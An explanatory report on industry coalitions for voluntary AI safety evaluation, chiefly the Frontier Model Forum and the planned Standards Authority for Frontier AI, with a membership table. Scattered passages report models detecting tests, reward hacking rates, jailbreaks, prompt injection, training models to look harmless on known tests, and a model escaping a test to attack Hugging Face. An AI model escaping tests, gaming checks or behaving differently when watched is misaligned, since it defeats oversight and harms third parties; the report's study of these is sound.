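# Industry coalitions for voluntary AI safety evaluation and the developers that join them

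## What is an industry coalition for AI safety evaluation?

An industry coalition for AI safety evaluation is a standing body through which several AI companies, most of them competitors, agree on, pay for or carry out tests of whether their models are dangerous. The main one in operation is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

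### Frontier developers

Frontier developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A general-purpose model can write text and code, analyse documents and operate other software, whereas an older system might do only one task, such as reading X-rays or filtering spam.

Because the frontier keeps moving, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defines it relative to older models. For membership purposes, a model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, judged on common benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. Roughly speaking, it has to beat last year's best, so a company eight months behind the leaders qualifies, but one two years behind does not. The FMF deliberately made the definition broad to include more of the firms that could contribute to its work.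 Still, a year is a long time in this industry, where TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within a ten-day period.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The tester typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model could do if a user asked and nothing blocked it, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or guiding a novice through a step in making a biological weapon. Others examine behaviour, such as whether the model lies or takes actions that nobody assigned to it. A third group tests safeguards, which are the refusals and filters a developer adds to block misuse. In these tests, skilled people usually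 try to get round the safeguards. An auditor, by contrast, is an outsider who checks whether a company follows its own stated safety practices.

Developers tend to test a model's capabilities before its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report on how its members use outside testers, describes two stages. The developer first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

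A strong evaluation result in a dangerous field can decide which features the public gets and which are limited to vetted customers, and hacking is the plainest example. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. Such a model would be useful to people who break into computers as well as to those who patch Firefox, and OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Anthropic similarly offers two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin notes that Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to business customers who reach it through a separate security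 product.

The timing of a test matters because release is hard to undo. A developer that finds a fault before release can fix it and test again, limit which customers get the model, or hold it back. If testing waits until after release, users may find the fault first. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters the developer has published so that others can run and alter it.

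Even so, test results do not guarantee that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize from results beyond the specific setting of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A test can also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system. A high score may reflect real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. All developers face such problems, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit from working on them together.

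### What makes a coalition

In this report, an industry coalition for AI safety evaluation is a standing body whose members include several AI developers that work together on testing. It has staff, money and a way of making decisions that continues after the founding announcement. A trade association that only lobbies or holds conferences does not qualify.

The FMF clearly has the first two features. The founding companies committed to giving it a charter, a governance structure and funding when they announced it in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. It is now a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business associations. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, leads it, representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board, and members' fees fund it. The FMF says it does not lobby. To be admitted, an applicant must show, among other things, that it has the expertise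 and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the FMF's *Membership*.

The FMF fits the shared-work part of the definition less closely. Its members write about testing and exchange relevant information, but the FMF does not test their models. This still meets the definition, though barely, because agreeing on how to test is one of the things a coalition may do.

### Four arrangements that resemble a coalition

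News reports often mention coalitions alongside pledges, evaluators' associations, government consortia and testing contracts. These are easy to confuse, partly because the same companies take part in several of them.

The leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a pledge in Paris on 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers that signed promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". On a literal reading, a company could sign without changing what it does. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluation and a public repository of results, which may turn the pledge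 into something more like an institution if they are built. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Google and Meta had not signed when Canada announced its signature, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The White House Accord, which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also a pledge. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines make the Accord more demanding than a statement of principle, but they do not create a shared testing body.

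An industry coalition brings together AI developers, while an association of evaluators brings together the organisations that test their models. One such association is the AI Evaluator Forum, whose name is easily confused with that of the Frontier Model Forum. The Evaluator Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, an AI research non-profit. NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for a test and includes questions about conflicts of interest. The interests of evaluators and developers can diverge, because evaluators want time and access that developers have to provide.

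In a government-run consortium, a public agency convenes the members and sets the terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and took on a broader remit and a new name in May 2026. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation with something to contribute may apply, from any country, and those NIST selects sign a research agreement. The consortium's task groups work on subjects including evaluation methods, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security, so its work overlaps considerably with the FMF's.

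NIST also controls how members publicly describe their membership. The permitted wording includes a statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and does not endorse any. NIST presumably expected that customers would mistake a line like "member of the NIST AI Consortium" for an endorsement. Customers could misread FMF membership the same way.

Governments also pool this work across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) connects state AI institutes, and in July 2026 it issued guidance for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance covers testing step by step, starting with the choice of objectives, and includes how to elicit a model's full capabilities.

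Finally, a contract joins one developer to one tester. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's, which NPR describes as the first embedded partnership in the field. Such an arrangement can involve far more testing than a coalition does, but it binds only the two parties and creates no common standard for comparing Anthropic's models with those of its rivals.

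### Three jobs a coalition might do

A coalition that describes its work as "evaluation" may write testing methods, run tests, or certify testers, which are very different tasks.

Writing methods means agreeing on what to measure and how. Without agreed methods, two testers who examine the same model for the same danger may design their studies so differently that nobody can compare the results, as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) acknowledges. Most of the FMF's testing-related work is on methods. It has published technical reports on how to define risks and set thresholds, assess capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside testers. It also tries to get this material into official standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked NIST to add a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models to a draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and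 validation (TEVV). The FMF says its reports mainly describe what members do or have considered doing, and do not prescribe standards.

Running tests itself would be a much bigger step for a coalition. Its own staff, or laboratories it pays, would examine each member's model before release. They would need access to unreleased models that members keep secret from one another, a great deal of computing power, and specialists in fields such as virology. At present, developers' own employees do this work, as do outside organisations that developers engage and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

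Certifying testers means deciding which outside organisations are competent and independent enough for their results to count. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. A certifier also needs a standard to certify against, and the FMF says prescribed standards for this kind of testing do not yet exist. A coalition therefore has to write methods first, although running tests or certifying testers would tell the public much more about any particular model.

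The formal mandates of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) fit the modest end of this range. They are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. None of them involves passing or failing a model. Information sharing is probably the most concrete of the three. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* reports that members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A company that discovers a new jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, can therefore warn the others. Such warnings could prevent harm, but they don't give customers an assessment of any member's model.

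### What "voluntary" means

These evaluations are voluntary. No law compels a developer to let outsiders test a model before release, so a developer can refuse a test or limit it. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The developer can also ignore the result, because it decides whether to release the model.

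The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models, but an accompanying Code of Practice says developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the United States, stricter measures were still proposals on 20 November 2026, when *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on a Californian plan for independent monitors at AI companies and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

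Joining a coalition does not by itself limit this freedom. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members decide whether and when to use outside testers and how deep the testing should go, and it notes that their aims and approaches often differ. Two members may therefore test their models quite differently. One developer might join because it already tests carefully and wants others to do the same, and another because membership requires little and looks responsible. Customers, regulators and the public cannot distinguish these two developers by their membership alone.

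## Which developers belong to which bodies?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named them in his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, on 4 June 2026. xAI, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral are not members. Neither are the leading Chinese developers, which here means Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

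Nearly all the large US developers belong to the government-run NIST AI Consortium. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026 to build open security tools, includes Mistral and xAI but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the table, "no" means the developer was not among the known members or signatories on the date given, and "not found" means no public list or report shows whether it had joined or signed.

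| Developer | FMF (4 June 2026) | SAFA working group (September 2026) | NIST AI Consortium (20 October 2026) | Open Secure AI Alliance (October 2026) | White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Paris Declaration (9 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
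| Microsoft | yes | not found | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | not found | yes | yes | no | not found |
| Meta | yes | not found | yes | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | not found | yes | yes | yes | not found |
| Nvidia | no | not found | yes | yes | yes | not found |
| Mistral | no | not found | no | yes | no | not found |
| Leading Chinese developers | no | not found | no | no | no | not found |

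The column for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is based on news reports, because SAFA has not launched yet. The Paris entries for Google and Meta come from BetaKit's early report, and either company may have signed since.

The bodies require very different things of their members, so a developer that belongs to more of them does not necessarily test its models more carefully. Of the bodies already operating, the FMF is the most selective and works most directly on evaluation.

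### From four members to six

The four founding companies introduced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023 and announced its executive director that October, according to the list in the FMF's *Publications*. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. To join, both had to show that they were deploying frontier models or actively building towards them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. No other company had joined by June 2026.

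The FMF is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If all six members paid equal fees, each contributed about half a million dollars in 2025. This revenue is enough to employ people who write reports and run working groups, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of testing every new model from six large developers, which may be one reason the FMF does not try.

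In December 2025, most of the FMF's six board members worked in policy. Anthropic's representative was its head of global affairs, OpenAI's was its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's led its work on frontier policy and public affairs. The board had no outside directors, so the companies that follow the FMF's advice also oversee the people who write it.

### What a company must show to get in

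The rule on capability covers deploying frontier models as well as developing them, so an applicant that mainly sells cloud access to other developers' models could apparently meet it.

The Frontier Model Forum also requires applicants to have a track record on safety. To meet this requirement, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society.

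Members commit to taking part in the FMF's workshops and activities and to funding its work for at least three years. If that period began when each company joined, the four founders completed theirs in July 2026, and Amazon and Meta will complete theirs in May 2027.

These rules mostly require that a process exist. A company can satisfy the rule on delays with a review that could cause a delay but never has. It can also support third-party evaluation without letting outsiders test every model. The requirement to publish guidelines is probably the strictest in practice, because anyone can check whether a company has met it. The published criteria include no regular re-examination of members and no procedure for expelling them.

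### Testing the definition of a frontier model

To meet the FMF's definition on its release date, 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had to outperform every model that developers had widely deployed by 9 November 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. PYMNTS reported in late 2026 that Anthropic's Claude topped AI rankings, ahead of current rivals, so Fable 5.2 almost certainly outperforms those older models too.

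However, the standard keeps rising. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so it joined the comparison a year later, two weeks after Fable 5.2 launched. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier without getting any worse, once a better model has been out for a year.

The Frontier Model Forum's definition counts high-risk capabilities as well as ordinary benchmarks, so a model with middling general scores might qualify because it is unusually good at breaking into computers. The definition leaves open whether a model qualifies if it beats last year's best on some benchmarks but loses on others.

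Lawmakers have mostly avoided such comparisons by counting the computing power used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in EU law and at 10^26 in California and New York. This measure is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But a model that crosses the threshold stays above it however outdated it becomes, and a model trained with less computing power could outperform last year's best and still fall below it. The FMF's definition follows performance more closely, but it requires someone to run the comparison.

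### What the FMF has produced on evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published eighteen issue briefs and five longer technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. Many are about testing. An early brief from July 2024 set out best practices for safety evaluations, and two briefs from that December proposed ways to classify such evaluations. Four of the technical reports came out in 2025, and the fifth, on cyber risks, came out in February 2026. The FMF calls its account of capability assessments a snapshot of current practices because the science is changing fast.

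The FMF's work on biological safety has moved from classifying tests toward agreement on a threshold for concern. Its December 2024 brief sorted the tests by method and subject. In March 2025 the FMF proposed three tiers for reporting the results: what developers should tell the public, what they should share only within trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep to themselves. Detailed results might help someone build a weapon, which is a good reason to restrict them, but doing so also limits what outsiders can verify. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

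The FMF's most concrete method so far is a scale for rating jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened version 1.0 for public comment until 21 December 2026. The scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. An assessor gives each one a score from zero to three on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak offers an attacker beyond what is already available.
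- **Capability scope:** how many kinds of attack it makes possible.
- **Ease of deployment:** how readily an attacker could use it.
- **Ease of discovery:** how readily an attacker could find it.

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain carries the most weight and limits how much the others can change it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that only helps someone carry one out gains them little and scores zero. It would score higher if the attack were better than the ones for sale. A jailbreak scores three if it lets the model perform about as well in an attack as it would with no safeguards. Because the comparison is with the tools that exist at the time, the same jailbreak could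 score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

A common scale would help people decide which flaw to fix first. Anthropic had already proposed a framework, arguing that developers and governments lacked an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. One company's framework cannot solve that problem unless its competitors use it too, so a coalition is better placed to establish a common scale.

The FMF still plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings on this scale, and according to Tom's Hardware it advises against relying on the system until then. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the FMF's announcement, but nobody from Meta did. Meta's absence may mean very little, since the company was still on the membership list in June.

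### Grants and warnings

The FMF has also paid other people to build tests through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with $12 million and philanthropic backers including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The FMF took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close.

The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In a second round in November 2025, it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, several times its own annual revenue.

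The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, and tests whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. A model that has only memorised textbooks should score lower on it than on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In December 2025, the FMF reported that these were awaiting a review for information hazards. These grants may turn out to be the FMF's most useful contribution to evaluation, because developers outside the FMF can also use the resulting tests.

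By contrast, only the member firms that signed the March 2025 information-sharing agreement benefit from it. The agreement covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and a model's ability to act autonomously. The FMF says it wants to refine the agreement to support wider collaboration.

### What is public about members' compliance

All members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have made their frontier AI frameworks public, and each framework lists advanced cyber threats among the main risks, according to the FMF's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A frontier AI framework is a developer's own plan for managing severe risks, including its capability thresholds and how it will assess whether a model has reached them.

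Outsiders can read what each company has promised in these plans, but they cannot learn from the FMF whether the company kept its promises. The FMF's annual report of December 2025 covers its publications, grants, information-sharing and finances but contains no assessment of any member's conduct, and its list of publications up to July 2026 doesn't include one either.

Independent tests give some idea of how members' models behave, but they don't show whether the developers followed their own procedures. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Both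 companies are founding members of the FMF. Grok 4.7, from the non-member xAI, had a rate of 50.9%.

The ranking also depends on the model and the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Members' results can vary widely, even within one company.

### xAI used the FMF's work without joining

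A developer does not need to be a member to use the FMF's methods. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December 2025, xAI said it referred to "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum (e.g., red-teaming protocols)". Red-teaming means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. xAI's benchmarks also included the Virology Capabilities Test, which its competitors had helped to pay for.

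The FMF should want this if its aim is safer AI across the industry. It also lets a company get much of the benefit without paying fees, meeting the entry rules or telling rivals about its own problems. xAI still could not get the private warnings that members exchange.

Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June 2026, no longer mentions the FMF. It still cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. It also borrows several terms from the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have rewritten the document mainly with European regulators in mind. xAI may still use the FMF's methods, but it no longer publicly says that it does.

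Other changes make xAI's testing harder to follow. The December version named its benchmarks and set numerical limits for releasing a model. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The June version gives no such limits and refers to unnamed "public and internal benchmarks". However, it requires evaluations before a model's public release, which is a firmer commitment if xAI keeps to it.

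### The NIST AI Consortium and MLCommons

xAI does sit alongside its main US rivals in the NIST AI Consortium, which had about 190 members on 20 October 2026. The list published by NIST has xAI under the name SpaceXAI, and Nvidia through its public-sector subsidiary. It also includes third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as banks, universities, a seed company and the New York Public Library. The FMF is a member in its own right, having joined as a founding member in February 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*.

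The consortium can have such a broad membership because it works on measurement in general. NIST does not evaluate commercial products there, so joining does not subject a developer's model to testing. One of the six task groups is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will give to the private organizations that develop standards. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

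The renaming in May removed "safety" from the consortium's name. FedScoop describes this as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump, whose administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. Both CAISI and the consortium belong to NIST, but only CAISI tests frontier models. NIST (2026) said that it would choose consortium members from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Foreign organisations may apply, but Mistral and the leading Chinese developers were still missing from the membership list in October.

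One consortium member, MLCommons, does test models. It is an association of companies and universities that grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which sends a chat model thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the answers on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons has published grades for named models from competing developers, which the FMF has never done.

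AILuminate, however, measures only how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a hazardous prompt, which is narrower than what worries most people about frontier models. A good grade is little evidence of whether the model could hack into a bank if someone removed its safeguards, or whether it would take actions that nobody had assigned to it. The published grades also covered models that were already available, so they were no substitute for testing before release.

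### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is chiefly a cybersecurity project, though its publicity uses the word "safety". Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, shortly after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the break-in with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI later revealed that one of its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test.

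The alliance's founders concluded that defenders need powerful models they can inspect, alter and run on their own machines, so its members build and share tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists a Microsoft system in which several AI agents search for exploitable bugs, Hugging Face's safer file format for model weights, and Nvidia's framework for making agents' behaviour easier to test and audit. Some of these tools could help an evaluator, but the alliance does not use them to test its members' models. Nvidia announced no entry rules comparable to the FMF's.

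The alliance also has a political aim. Nvidia wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warns against blanket restrictions on them. An industry letter supporting open-weight AI appeared the Friday before the launch. Meta and Microsoft were among the early signatories, and Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the letter but did not join the alliance.

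StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35 Members* listed Microsoft, Mistral and xAI as members at launch, but not Amazon. By October 2026, Nvidia listed about 120 names, including Amazon, and called them all "inaugural partners". Z.ai was not on the list, even though the alliance's main example involved its model.

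## What would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI do?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would write common safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. According to press reports from September 2026, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, make the companies' earlier safety promises specific, and certify auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are planning SAFA, had not decided whether it would test models itself. As far as is publicly known, SAFA had not launched by December 2026.

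### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published his proposal for the authority on 14 July 2026, after months of briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The month before, a US export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis thought such ad hoc dealings with the government could not last, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

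In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds and that writes rules for its members. It regulates US brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis expected the AI industry to provide most of the new body's funding, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on its board.

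Under his plan, the body would choose benchmarks and decide what scores mark the frontier, then update both as models improve. A developer whose model reached those scores would become a "Frontier Lab". Each lab would share new frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test what they could do in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. Testers could also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would take part in national security tests.

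The essay's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, although Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the period as at least 30 days. A developer that handed over its model five days before release would therefore comply. An independent test under AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, often needs twenty working days, which would just about fit into 30 days but not into five.

At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers, because they know their models best. But the developers would also learn what the tests contain, so Hassabis wanted the body to build up its own held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance. Otherwise a developer could, deliberately or not, train a model to look harmless on the known questions while it remained dangerous on others.

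Testing would become compulsory once the body's methods had proved "effective and robust", and a frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gave no date and did not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads research at the safety non-profit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

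The heads of the other two companies had wanted different kinds of oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. Altman still called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it.

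### From a federal plan to a private one

The White House was considering something similar. Within days of the essay, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not reviewed it. It would have let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. Banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking, while AI companies wanted the government to treat them more predictably.

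Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had raised concerns with Trump about an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

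By early September, two options remained, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. One was a FINRA-style body that the regulated companies would fund. The other was a voluntary scheme like the American film industry's ratings.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to build a framework with the government, but that effort stalled and the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in any further, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese account of The Information's reporting. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported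 the body's provisional name and the decision to go ahead without government oversight.

That decision removed an important part of the original plan. Hassabis treated voluntary testing as a stage on the way to compulsory testing, which only a government can impose. SAFA could still complete the voluntary stage and prove that its tests work.

The working group had also started to discuss candidates for SAFA's leading posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were candidates for scientific adviser. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the field well, but both have ties that could complicate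 the job. METR might one day need SAFA's certification, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

### The reported tasks

The founders want SAFA to have more power than the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which leaves testing decisions to its members. SAFA's reported tasks are more demanding than the FMF's mandates, but how much more depends on details the companies had not settled in September.

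"Support" for third-party testing before release is the vaguest of the authority's planned tasks. It could mean money, shared methods or rules on how much access a tester gets. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a system in which outside organisations would run the tests and common criteria would apply to the results. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now each judge risk under their own framework, so the same biology test result might lead one company to add safeguards and another to carry on. Rules on access could help just as much. A minimum testing period for every member would stop companies from gaining a few weeks on their rivals by cutting the tests short.

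SAFA would standardise how developers report safety and security incidents. According to Dünya, this would include agreeing which incidents count as serious and what information to share, for example when a model enters another system unexpectedly or gets round its restrictions. These examples may be the newspaper's own. Incident reporting became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

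FMF members already exchange private warnings. A SAFA rule would add most to these if it made companies report their own failures to someone outside the FMF by a deadline. Few companies would volunteer such reports alone, because competitors could use them to win customers.

SAFA would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes this as setting practical benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic made a loose promise on independent testing in the Paris Declaration. SAFA might turn it into a rule that an approved evaluator gets twenty working days with every frontier model.

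Hassabis's essay suggests other promises that could become rules, such as publishing technical details of each model, vetting key staff and paying for safety research. The companies' existing policies differ, so SAFA would have to choose among them. The weakest version of each promise would be the easiest to agree on, because no founding company would have to change what it does.

Finally, SAFA would certify auditors. Accounts of the plan use the word "auditor" loosely, so certification might also cover the evaluators that test models. According to Dünya, a claim of independent testing would no longer be enough, because the tester would also have to meet standards for expertise, technical capacity and security.

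SAFA's three founding companies may need auditors before it can certify any, because they signed the White House Accord and are each due to hire one by the end of December 2026. If SAFA launches in 2027, one of its first decisions could be whether to certify those auditors. Rejecting one would be awkward, but it would be early evidence that SAFA can act against its founders' interests.

### What the companies had not decided

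The biggest open question was whether SAFA would test models itself. Hassabis's essay gives this job to the standards body, but in September the working group was still debating it. To test models, SAFA would need a far larger budget than the FMF's, and its founders would have to trust its staff with their unreleased models. If SAFA only writes standards, it will depend on the same small group of outside evaluators that developers use now.

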